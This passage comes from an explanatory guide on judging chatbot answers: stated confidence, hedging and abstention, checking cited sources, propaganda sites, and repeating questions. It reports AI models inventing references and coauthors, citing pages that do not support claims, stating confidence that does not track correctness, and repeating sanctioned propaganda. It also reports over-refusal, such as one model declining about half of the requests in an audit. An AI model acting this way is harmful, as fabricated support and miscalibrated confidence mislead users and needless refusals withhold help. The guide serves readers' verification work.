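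The instruction sets the threshold, but the model still has to estimate its chances of being right, and it may do so badly. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) suggests one reason. Models answered a question, stated their confidence, and later chose whether to pass the answer on to a user or abstain. In four models tested without reasoning, stated confidence generally predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Its AUC for correctness was 0.51–0.68. The models' computed probabilities for the answer options did better, at 0.62–0.80, but chatbot users don't normally see them. Stated confidence followed the same pattern in four reasoning models. It may therefore be a better guide to whether a model will stick to an answer than to whether the answer is true.

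*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that models have well-calibrated internal information about their accuracy, but that their stated confidence largely fails to reflect it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in one presented as the user's. A user could start a new conversation, present the model's answer as a friend's, and ask how likely it is to be right. This may lower the model's stated confidence, but the same experiments found no clear difference between the models' confidence in right and wrong answers, so the lower figure isn't necessarily a better guide.

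A record of past results is a more dependable correction. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, the 90% answers in the table above earn $15 - 3 \times 5 = 0$ points, and the 60% answers earn $12 - 3 \times 8 = -12$. This chatbot's 90% answers were right only 75% of the time, so a user who needs 75% accuracy should ignore any answer with a stated confidence below 90%.

### How readers respond to wording and length

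A model's internal probabilities are a better guide to which of its answers are right than people's judgments. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with a model's answer and, in most cases, an explanation. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o.

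When participants read the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates had an AUC of 0.59–0.60, compared with 0.75–0.78 for the models' internal probabilities on the same answers. Participants also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, perhaps partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. Accuracy on the multiple-choice sets was therefore only about 50–55%, and people used to easier questions would expect better.

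In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Each was long, short or limited to the answer and the statement of confidence. For GPT-3.5, the long versions had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Participants trusted the answer less when the wording was less sure. They also trusted longer explanations more, but the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC, which measures how well they did this, was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers with no explanation.

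Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a chatbot whose wording matched its internal confidence, by keeping only the ratings in which the two agreed. Participants' estimates of whether the chatbot was right became better calibrated and better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't become more accurate, because most people in the study didn't know enough to replace a wrong answer with a right one. Readers can take a well-placed "I'm not sure" as a sign that they need to consult another source.

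The participants couldn't look anything up, and the models are now old, but experiments from 2026 suggest that the way a chatbot presents uncertainty still affects people in unhelpful ways. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty on individual words or word pieces made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at spotting errors. Marking it on the relations within an answer made them click fewer links and run fewer searches, perhaps because they felt the answer had already been checked. Marking it once for the whole answer lowered people's confidence in their own final answers.

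A general warning that appears under every answer can't indicate which answers are wrong. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested ways of telling people about the risks of using chatbots for health information. The warnings lowered trust in chatbots, but people remained just as confident in their decisions about whether to rely on them. More specific cues can mislead. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a review of earlier experiments, notes that access to sources may help people identify incorrect answers, but that citations can raise trust even when they offer weak support.

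Length makes an answer more appealing without adding evidence, so it can help to ask for a one-sentence answer first and judge it before reading the explanation.

### When a chatbot hedges or declines too often

A chatbot that adds "this may not be accurate" to everything is no more useful than one that sounds certain about everything. If it hedges on 90% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones, a hedge doesn't change the probability that an answer is right. Yona and colleagues point out that such hedging can match the model's overall error rate and still give no information about any particular answer.

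Abstaining also has a drawback, because a model that can't reliably identify its errors has to withhold right answers along with wrong ones. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUC of 0.71. It had to discard 52% of its right answers to cut its error rate to 5%. With an AUC of 0.85, about the best they found reported for realistic factual questions, it would still lose about 28%. The loss fell below 5% only at an AUC of 0.95 or more.

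Real abstentions can be better targeted than that. When Kalai and colleagues made GPT-5-mini guess instead of abstaining, their figures imply that only about 9% of the additional answers were right, so its abstentions had mostly withheld wrong answers. Abstentions were less well targeted in Kumaran's experiment, where the models always abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones, but by only 3–22 percentage points.

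Developers have to choose how readily a model answers when it is unsure, and the choice can change from one version to the next. Anthropic reports that its model Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without search. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

A refusal to answer doesn't always mean that the model lacks the answer. In the test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, most refusals to answer questions about the wording of books were over copyright. A model can also rate its confidence too low. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in all four categories of question, so a reader who ignored every answer it rated below 75% would have discarded some that were more reliable than their ratings implied.

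Yona and colleagues argue that a model should often give an uncertain answer with a suitable hedge instead of withholding it. This works best when the reader can easily check the answer. If a chatbot doesn't give a museum's opening date, the reader can ask for its best guess and a probability. "Possibly 1887, about 40% likely" is too uncertain to put in a guidebook, but the reader can use it to decide which year of the local newspaper to search first.

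## Checking the sources a chatbot cites

Readers can check a chatbot's citation by opening the source, whereas the chatbot's stated confidence comes from the same model as its answer. A citation proves little until someone checks it. The source may not exist, or the chatbot may credit it to the wrong people. The source may also cover the right topic without containing the claim, or it may state the claim and be wrong. Four checks, done in order, catch most of these failures. The times below are rough estimates for one citation.

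| Check | Time | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Under a minute with a working link, about five without one | An invented article with a plausible title |
| Are its details right? | One or two minutes | A real article with invented coauthors |
| Does it state the claim? | Two minutes for a web page, up to 15 for a research paper | A page on the right topic that doesn't contain the claim |
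| Is it a good source for that claim? | Two to ten minutes | A page that states the claim without good evidence |

As an example, suppose a chatbot gives this answer, which is made up but refers to a real article:

> More than half of the references that ChatGPT gives are invented. Source: Walters, Chen and Morris, "Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT", *Scientific Reports*, 2023.

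### Does the source exist?

If the citation has a link, opening it is usually enough. Otherwise, the reader can search the web for the exact title in quotation marks, then try a scholarly index such as Google Scholar or, for a book, a library catalogue. If that finds nothing, searching for the authors' surnames and two or three words from the title may work. The last resort is the journal's contents page for the year cited. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) did the same for a reference to a 2021 conference paper called "Heimdallr", going through the complete proceedings and finding no such paper. For the reference in the example, searching for the title leads straight to an article on the journal's website, so that source exists.

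A title search can miss real work. Xu and colleagues examined one reference that gave a much shorter version of a real paper's title, and they found the original only after an extensive manual search. Their software failed to match 2,530 references in published computer science papers, but people who checked them by hand found that 1,301 were valid. The work took 16 people about a month, with at least two checks of each reference. If they worked on it full time, that is about an hour per reference, so most readers will do better to look for another source when a reference is hard to find.

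Databases also omit some real sources. In *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a test of tools that detect false legal citations, the database CourtListener could not find roughly 10% of the real citations because they came from the services Westlaw and Lexis. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), the AI conference ICLR reported a significant rate of false alarms when it automatically screened papers' references in 2026.

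A search result doesn't prove that a work exists if it only shows that other people have cited it. Google Scholar lists some works only because they appear in reference lists. Xu and colleagues checked one such entry, about detecting tampered computer chips, and found that the journal's archive had no such paper and that the volume and page numbers didn't fit. Published reference lists have also become weaker evidence. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) cites an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers, in which about one paper in 277 had at least one fabricated reference in early 2026, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. It is safer to look for the article itself, or at least its abstract on the publisher's site.

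Asking a chatbot whether a reference is real doesn't work well. Xu and colleagues tested 13 models with search switched on, giving them 50 valid and 50 invalid references. On average, the models classified 38% of the references correctly, compared with the about 50% expected from random guessing.

### How often models invent references

In four audits from 2026, researchers asked models for references and then searched scholarly databases for each one. Xu and colleagues asked for lists of 10, 20 or 30 references in 40 areas of computer science. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) covered structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) gave models 144 questions under five kinds of prompt. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*,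 Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked the models to supply it.

| Audit | Models | Search | Share not matched to a real work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 13, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Tested both off and on | 14.2% (DeepSeek V3.1) to 94.9% (Hunyuan-A13B) |
| Naser | 10 small and mid-sized, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 | Off | 11.4% (GPT-5-mini) to 56.8% (Haiku 4.5) |
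| Zhao and colleagues | Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B | Off | 52.5% to 99.9%, including uncertain cases |
| Topaz and colleagues | 26, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Off | 10.2% (Opus 4.8) to 98.4% (Ministral 3B) |

These percentages depend on the test as well as the model. DeepSeek V3.1 had a failure rate of 14.2% in the first audit and 28.9% in the second. In the biomedical audit, only 45.4% of its responses named a real paper with an identifier that led to it. Xu and colleagues also found that average rates varied by subject, from 28.8% for research on language processing to 80.2% for research on digital libraries. Their prompt required an exact number of references and didn't allow an empty list, so a model that followed it couldn't abstain.

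A strict matching rule can make real references look invented. Naser counted a reference as hallucinated if it scored below 80 out of 100 for similarity to the closest database record. But a model with web search checked 75 references that had scored 65–79 and classified 71 as genuine. Counting every reference in that score band as real lowers the range of hallucination rates from 11.4–56.8% to 9.3–23.8%. Only 6% of the references that failed the strict rule had no detectable resemblance to any publication, and many of the others were garbled versions of real titles. Naser concludes that models mostly recall part of a real reference and reconstruct the rest imperfectly.

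Zhao and colleagues could confirm at most 47.5% of any model's references, but they didn't conclude that the rest were fake. Their software classed 36–61% of references as uncertain. When they checked 35 of these by hand, 16 were fabricated, four were real and 15 remained uncertain.

Requests for recent work are riskier than requests for classics. When Zhao and colleagues asked for references from a set range of recent years, the share they could confirm fell from 38.1% to 11.9% for Claude Sonnet and from 23.5% to 1.9% for GPT-4o. Nearly all the references had dates within the requested range, so the models appeared to have followed the instruction. Naser found failure rates of 74.1% for "recent" papers and 55.0% for "seminal" ones. Both are higher than the overall rate of about 42%, probably because that rate also includes prompts in which models chose from a list of real papers.

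Topaz and colleagues tested 26 models in April and July 2026, before the release of GPT-6, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2. Among the five models released in 2026, 35.3% of responses were fabricated references. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate of all 26, but it declined 52.1% of the requests, and 21.3% of the references it did give were fabricated. The test may have been unusually hard, because 50 of the 69 passages used had contained a fabricated reference when published, so there may not always have been a suitable real one.

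None of these audits shows how often a chatbot invents references when it uses its own web search. Xu and colleagues turned on search through an outside service, but it made no consistent difference, and GPT-5's failure rate rose from 42.5% to 59.0%. But that service's search may work differently from ChatGPT's, and in a test of web-searching models described below, nearly all the links worked.

If several models give the same reference, it probably exists. Naser found a matching publication for 16.5% of the titles that only one model gave, 87.4% of those that two gave and 95.6% of those that three or more gave. Models that lack a suitable reference tend to invent different ones, while a well-known paper appears in all their training texts. These figures may overstate how well this method works, since some prompts gave every model the same list of real papers. Models from the same company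 are also less independent of each other. Of all the titles that GPT-5-mini or GPT-5-nano gave, 54% came from both, compared with 15–25% for most pairs of models. Searching for a title is quicker than asking three chatbots, and it also finds the article, which the reader needs for the other checks.

### Are its details right?

The reader compares the title, every author, the journal, the year and any volume or page numbers with the publisher's record. If the citation includes a DOI (a permanent identifier for an article), it should lead to the same article.

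In the example, the title, journal and year are right, but the record lists only two authors, W. H. Walters and E. I. Wilder. The chatbot has invented Chen and Morris. This is the most common kind of error in references to real papers. When Topaz and colleagues looked at references that named a real paper and had a working identifier, they found the following:

| Detail | Correct |
|---|---|
| Journal | 97.1% |
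| Year | 95.8% |
| Authors | 51.7% |
| All of these | 48.3% |

When a chatbot's citation had errors in its list of authors, usually the first name was right and the rest were invented. A reader who checks only the first surname and the year, as in "Walters et al., 2023", would miss most of these errors.

Models that name real papers equally often can differ greatly in how often they get the authors right. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each named a real paper with a working identifier in about 77% of responses, but Opus gave the right authors for 78.7% of those papers and Sonnet for only 28.7%. Opus got every detail right in only 54.6% of its responses, and that was the highest rate among the 26 models.

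Identifiers can be wrong as well. One model gave the exact title of a heart study with the identifier of an orthodontics paper, and another gave the title of an immunotherapy paper with the identifier of an economics paper. A reader who looks up only the identifier might conclude that the study doesn't exist, and one who searches only for the title might copy the wrong identifier.

A wrong coauthor suggests that the model produced the reference from memory, without access to the article. The claim may still be true, but it needs a careful check.

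A reader can check a news citation by comparing its headline, publisher, date and link with the original article. In early 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave excerpts from news articles to eight chatbots that could search the web and asked them to identify each article. The researchers chose excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article in the first three results. The chatbots still answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. These products have changed a lot since then, but pasting a quoted sentence into a search engine is still a quick way to find out who published it.

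### Does it state the claim?

The reader first works out which statements the citation covers. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), a study of errors in AI-written research reports, told its annotators to look at the surrounding sentences too, since one citation at the end of a paragraph may cover all of it. The reader then searches the cited page for the claim's key number or name, and then for synonyms, because the chatbot may have paraphrased. Finally, the reader compares the passage with every part of the claim, including dates, quantities and conditions.

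*CompareDR* (2026), a method for evaluating such reports, sorts citations into those that support the claim, support part of it, contradict it, or don't provide enough material to tell. Three of its rules are useful to any reader:

- If the source backs only one part of the claim, the support is partial.
- If the page won't open, that doesn't count as a contradiction.
- If a different source backs the claim, the original citation still fails.

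The cited article partly supports the chatbot's claim in the example. As Naser recounts, Walters and Wilder had two versions of ChatGPT write short literature reviews on 42 topics, then checked all 636 references by hand. They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references were fabricated, but only 18% of GPT-4's. The chatbot's "more than half" is therefore true of GPT-3.5 but far too high for GPT-4. A more recent audit by Xu and colleagues found that 50.9% of GPT-5's references were invalid, but a claim about GPT-5 would need to cite that audit, since an article from 2023 can't support it.

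Support fails much more often than links do. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models search the web and write research reports with citations, as the "deep research" tools in commercial chatbots do. A program then opened each link, and a language model judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the claim. The results for four of the models were:

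| | Link worked | Page on the right topic | Page supported the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Fewer than half of the pages GPT-5.4 linked to supported its claims, but someone who only clicked on the links and glanced at the headlines would have found almost nothing wrong. When an answer includes links, the third check is therefore the most likely to reveal a problem.

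The support figures may be somewhat low. If a passage's only citation came at the end, the program applied it to every sentence in the passage, including any it wasn't meant to cover. The judge also counted uncertain cases as unsupported. The researchers had compared only 50–100 of its decisions with their own.

In a separate experiment, Onweller and colleagues varied how many times a model could use its search tools. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suggest that models mix up facts from different pages as the number of sources grows. The experiment covered only two models, but it gives a reason to doubt that a long list of sources is a sign of quality.

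Other tests have found that cited pages support more of what chatbots say. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) tested four chatbots with web search on, using 100 claims that fact-checkers had already investigated. The cited pages supported 86.0% of factual statements from Perplexity, 84.5% from GPT-5, 82.8% from GPT-4o and 74.1% from Qwen Chat. These figures are higher partly because a statement counted as supported if any page cited in the response backed it. A correct fact with the wrong link could therefore still pass, but a reader will normally open only the link beside the sentence.

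*OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations of real sources in three models' answers to biomedical research questions. Of these, 37.4% supported the claim, 46.7% supported part of it and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper. A second model, acting as judge, put the share of wrong papers at 10.6%, so these figures depend partly on the judge. The study found no detectable connection between citing a wrong paper and the rest of the answer being poorly grounded. A claim whose citation fails is unsupported but may still be true, so the reader has to check it separately.

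One reason for the failures is that a citation doesn't necessarily show where an answer came from. Some systems write the answer first and then look for pages to attach to it, and those pages may cover the same topic but lack the answer's details. Other times the chatbot has the right page but overstates the claims in it, as with the summaries of medical trials described earlier. Journalists in the EBU study also found serious sourcing issues in 31% of answers.

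### Is it a good source for that claim?

In 2024, a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström at the University of Gothenburg invented a disease called bixonimania, in which blue light from screens supposedly made people's eyes sore and darkened the skin around them. The team described it in a blog post and two preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. They made the hoax easy to spot. The lead author's listed university doesn't exist, and one paper thanked a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of a lab aboard the USS Enterprise.

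Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that chatbots treated the disease as real. Microsoft Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. If a chatbot had cited one of the preprints, the citation could have passed the first three checks, because the paper existed, its details could match the record, and it stated the claim. Only the fourth check would have exposed the problem, and reading the acknowledgements would have been enough.

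Looking for a second source might not have helped, because a paper in the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* cited one of the preprints and looked like an independent source on the disease. The journal retracted that paper in March 2026. Several chatbots began giving correct answers after *Nature* reported on the experiment in April, but the same thing could happen with any subject that only a few pages discuss.

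To judge a source, it helps to ask these questions:

1. Who published it? A web search for the publisher's name, leaving out its own site, often turns up more than its "About" page.
2. How could the author know? A page may report the author's own measurements or only repeat another page, in which case the original is the one to check.
3. Has anyone corrected or retracted it? Journals normally mark this at the top of the article's page.
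4. Does it apply to the time and place in question?
5. Do other sources agree, and did they get their information independently?

Whether a source is reliable depends on the claim it is cited for. A manufacturer's manual is an excellent source for what a boiler's error code means, but a poor one for whether the boiler breaks down less often than competing models.

In the example, Walters and Wilder ran the test themselves, described how they did it, and published it in a peer-reviewed journal. Their paper is a good source for how ChatGPT performed in 2023, though a poor one for how it performs now. The audit by Topaz and colleagues would be better for a recent model, at least in biomedicine. After all four checks, the example would need to read something like "In 2023, Walters and Wilder found that 55% of the references from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from GPT-4 were fabricated."

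### Propaganda and other unreliable sites

Some publishers set out to deceive. The Foundation to Battle Injustice presents itself as a human rights group, but Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of Russia's Wagner mercenaries, founded it, and the EU and the United States have sanctioned it. In July 2026, the British think tank Demos reported on how five companies' models handled 50 of the group's stories, including one claiming that Ukraine was putting soldiers' bodies into meat products. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that 16.6% of responses endorsed the material, repeated it uncritically or treated it as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the topic without mentioning that the source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected or debunked the claims in some way.

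These rates don't describe ordinary use. Demos built its prompts from the group's own stories, which made that group's website a likely search result. It also tested some models that few members of the public use. OpenAI said its model, GPT-4.1 Mini, had been available only to developers and was now retired.

Earlier tests gave mixed results. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) found that 5% of chatbot responses repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, usually with a warning. ISD, which researches extremism and disinformation, found that almost a fifth of responses about the war in Ukraine cited sources attributed to the Russian state. ISD's figure may be higher partly because a state news agency can count as a state source without being a disinformation site. ISD also found that questions biased in Russia's favour were more likely to bring up these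 sources, so neutral wording helps.

The "data voids" in the first study's title are topics that reliable publishers have written little about, so a search finds mostly unreliable pages. This can happen without anyone targeting chatbots. An obscure rumour may appear only on the site that started it, and a chatbot that searches for the rumour will find that site.

Vykopal and colleagues measured the quality of cited sites more broadly, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check and their own categories for government, research and other sites.

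| | Citations to credible sites | Citations to low-credibility sites | Conversations citing a disinformation site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 15% |

Only about 2% of GPT-5's citations were to low-credibility sites, but it cited an average of 20 sources per conversation, compared with six for Perplexity. As a result, about one conversation in seven included a disinformation site. The chatbot may sometimes have cited the site to debunk it. But when Qwen Chat cited a low-credibility site, about 60% of the factual statements in its response relied on such sites.

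The researchers chose subjects that attract misinformation, such as vaccines, climate change and the war in Ukraine, so answers about train times or recipes should cite better sources. They also rated whole websites, and a good newspaper can still publish a bad article, so a site's reputation can't replace checking the page itself.

### Why unopened citations raise trust

Few people do any of these checks. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ChatGPT their own questions through a website built for the study in March 2024. Each participant saw answers with zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the citations were random links taken from other people's questions.

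People trusted answers with citations more, even when the links were random, although they trusted relevant links more than random ones. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. The researchers attribute the effect of citations to "social proof", the tendency to accept something because others seem to endorse it. A citation looks like an endorsement from whoever wrote the source. It also makes an answer seem checkable, which can reassure even readers who never check it.

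Participants checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers, or 9.8%. Even that may overstate how often they read the sources, because they could see a citation's web address just by moving the mouse over it. People who checked citations trusted the answers less, but they may have checked because they already had doubts.

People open links even less often outside experiments. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked a link in Google's AI summary on only 1% of visits to results pages that had one. Many of them may have wanted only a quick answer, but without opening the links they couldn't tell whether the pages supported it. Experts don't always check sources carefully either. In a survey of 94 researchers by Xu and colleagues, 76.7% of those who reviewed papers for conferences or journals said they didn't check references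 thoroughly.

At five minutes per source, running all four checks on GPT-5's average of 20 sources would take an hour and 40 minutes. It makes sense to start with the citations for claims the reader plans to repeat or act on. Checking a few others at random gives some idea of the rest, but a small sample can easily miss problems. If 40% of an answer's citations don't support their claims, three chosen at random will all pass about 22% of the time, and five will all pass about 8% of the time.

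## Asking the same question again

Checking a source can take several minutes, and many answers cite none. Asking the question again takes seconds and can expose a guess, because a model's guesses tend to change from one attempt to the next, while answers it has learned well tend to stay the same.

This follows from the way a model picks its words. Suppose someone asks when a local museum opened. If the training text gave the date many times, the model may put 95% of its probability on 1887, so nearly every attempt produces that year. If the text never gave the date, the model may spread its probability evenly over ten plausible years. The chance that two separate attempts agree is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible answers:

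$$P(\text{match}) = \sum_i p_i^2$$

If the model has learned the date, the probability that two answers match is at least $0.95^2$, or about 90%. If it is guessing, the probability is $10 \times 0.1^2$, or 10%. Two matching answers are therefore about nine times as likely from a model that has learned the date. The three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai are typical of guessing.

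Getting the same answer twice means less when the question has few possible answers. Two random guesses at a yes-or-no question agree half the time, so "When did the museum open?" is a better test than "Did the museum open in 1887?"

### How to run the test

1. Write down the specific claim in the first answer, such as "1887".
2. Open a new conversation and ask the question in the same words, two or three times if the answer matters. In the old conversation, the model may simply repeat its first answer. If the chatbot remembers earlier conversations, a temporary chat avoids the same problem.
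3. Reword the question in another new conversation, without mentioning the answer: "In what year did the museum first admit visitors?"
4. Put the question to a model from a different company.
5. Compare what the answers mean and ignore how they put it. "It opened its doors in 1887" and "1887, I think" agree. "It opened its doors in 1889" disagrees with both, though most of its words match the first.

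Rewording a question can accidentally change its meaning. If a museum was founded in 1884 and opened to the public in 1887, two different answers may both be right. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) points out that disagreement reveals uncertainty but not its cause, so it helps to check that the answers describe the same event before concluding that the chatbot guessed.

Kalai and colleagues give an example of the fourth step. In November 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong. One real organisation with those initials is the Production Guild of Great Britain. Initials can have several meanings, so the disagreement alone didn't prove any answer wrong, but three unrelated answers were a reason to look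 it up.

### Measuring how much the answers differ

In 2023, Manakul and colleagues introduced SelfCheckGPT, which looks for hallucinations by generating several replies to the same prompt and finding statements on which they disagree. *HalluScan* (2026) credits Kuhn and colleagues with introducing semantic entropy, which compares the meanings of the replies. According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2024 that this measure can detect a subset of hallucinations called confabulations. Confabulations are arbitrary errors, such as an invented birthday.

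To calculate semantic entropy, one sorts the answers into groups with the same meaning. *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025) gives the example of "It's Paris" and "Paris, I think", which belong in one group. If $p_i$ is the share of answers in group $i$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Researchers who can see a model's computed probabilities may use those for $p_i$. A reader can just count. Suppose ten attempts at the museum question produce 1887 nine times and 1889 once:

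$$H = -(0.9 \ln 0.9 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.33$$

If they produce 1887 four times, 1889 three times and 1891 three times, the entropy is much higher:

$$H = -(0.4 \ln 0.4 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.3 \ln 0.3) \approx 1.09$$

Ten identical answers give 0, and ten different ones give $\ln 10$, or about 2.30.

Ten attempts are still a small sample. A model that gives its most common answer only 70% of the time in the long run will give it at least nine times out of ten in about 15% of such tests. More importantly, the formula doesn't measure whether the answers are true. The 9 to 1 split scores 0.33 whether the museum opened in 1887, 1889 or some other year.

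A long answer needs a separate comparison for each claim, since ten replies to a request for a painter's biography may agree on the birthplace and differ on the date of the first exhibition. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) describes a way to do this with 25 replies to the same prompt. A language model judges whether each reply supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither, and the entropy measures how widely the replies spread over those three groups. Someone doing this by hand should also check which group is the largest, because the entropy would be zero if all 25 replies contradicted the claim, just as it would if they all supported it.

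### Comparing two answers

Few readers will ask a question ten times, but Kalai and colleagues tested a version that needs only two answers. In February 2026 they had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer each of the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA twice, independently. They then showed each model its two answers and asked whether the answers were consistent. If the model said yes, the researchers kept the first answer. If it said no, they counted the reply as an abstention.

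The table compares this procedure with taking a single answer. The shares of wrong answers come from subtracting one published score from another, so they may be off by a percentage point.

| | Right, single answer | Right, after comparing | Wrong, single answer | Wrong, after comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
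| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

Comparing two answers cut errors for all four models, but it also cut accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly. For GPT-5, the check removed right answers to 7% of the questions and wrong answers to 30%. Of the answers it still gave, 75% were right, up from 53% without the check. This is usually better for readers, particularly since they can keep looking when the answers disagree. But a company whose model competes on accuracy has a reason not to build the check in.

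About a third of the wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 remained after the comparison, as did about two-thirds of those from Claude Opus 4.5. Claude had already abstained on about a third of the questions, so it may have withheld many of its less certain guesses, leaving errors that it made more consistently, though the experiment doesn't test that explanation. Even after the comparison, between 13% and 37% of the answers given were errors, depending on the model, so an answer that a model repeats can easily be wrong. SimpleQA asks about obscure facts, such as a nineteenth-century politician's years as vice president, so the error rate should be lower for everyday questions.

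### When the prompt states a penalty

The researchers then repeated the experiment with the scoring rule in the prompt. They worded the rule as partial credit for abstaining, which leads to the same best strategy as a penalty for errors. Half credit for "I don't know" corresponds to losing one point for a wrong answer, 75% credit to losing three, and 90% credit to losing nine.

With no penalty, the prompt told the models always to make their best guess. Abstaining would have been pointless, so each model picked the better of its two answers instead. This raised accuracy by one or two percentage points. With a penalty of one point, comparing two answers and abstaining when they differed raised the average score of every model:

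| Average score per question, penalty of 1 | Single answer | After comparing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Comparing answers also helped at the penalties of three and nine points. Without it, all four models had negative average scores at both penalties, worse than a model that replied "I don't know" to every question. A negative score means fewer than three right answers for every wrong one at a penalty of three points, and fewer than nine at a penalty of nine. A reader who tells a chatbot to answer only when it is 90% sure therefore still has reason to ask twice.

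### How often answers to easy questions change

Chatbots' answers can vary even when the question is easy. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people can answer, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four closely related versions. The researchers ran the prompts repeatedly and measured how often a model succeeded on one try and how often it succeeded consistently across a family.

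The top five models answered 96–98% of prompts correctly on a single try, and each could solve every family at least once. But they succeeded consistently on an average of only 85.8% of the families. The best result was 92.4%, which means that model still failed at least once in about one family in 13. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, attributes this result to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The 12 models that the researchers compared most closely could each solve at least 98.5% of the families at least once, but the least consistent of them succeeded consistently on only 18.6%.

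The exam probably makes chatbots look less dependable than they are on ordinary easy questions, because each original prompt was included only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries. Pictures accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and the prompts test perception, counting and simple reasoning far more than memory for facts. The results are most relevant to someone who photographs a medicine label or a timetable and asks the chatbot to read it. One correct reading doesn't guarantee the next, and asking again takes little effort.

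### The same questions every day

Repeating a question within a few minutes can miss changes that show up over weeks, as web pages change and companies update their products. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, looks at this longer period. The charity's fact-checkers and data scientists spent ten weeks putting the same questions to leading AI models every day. They scored the replies on five criteria:

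- factuality, including whether the reply fairly represents the evidence
- transparency about sources and uncertainty
- timeliness, including whether the chatbot recognizes that its information may be old
- consistency, both over time and across different wordings
- civic responsibility, which includes balance on questions that matter to democracy

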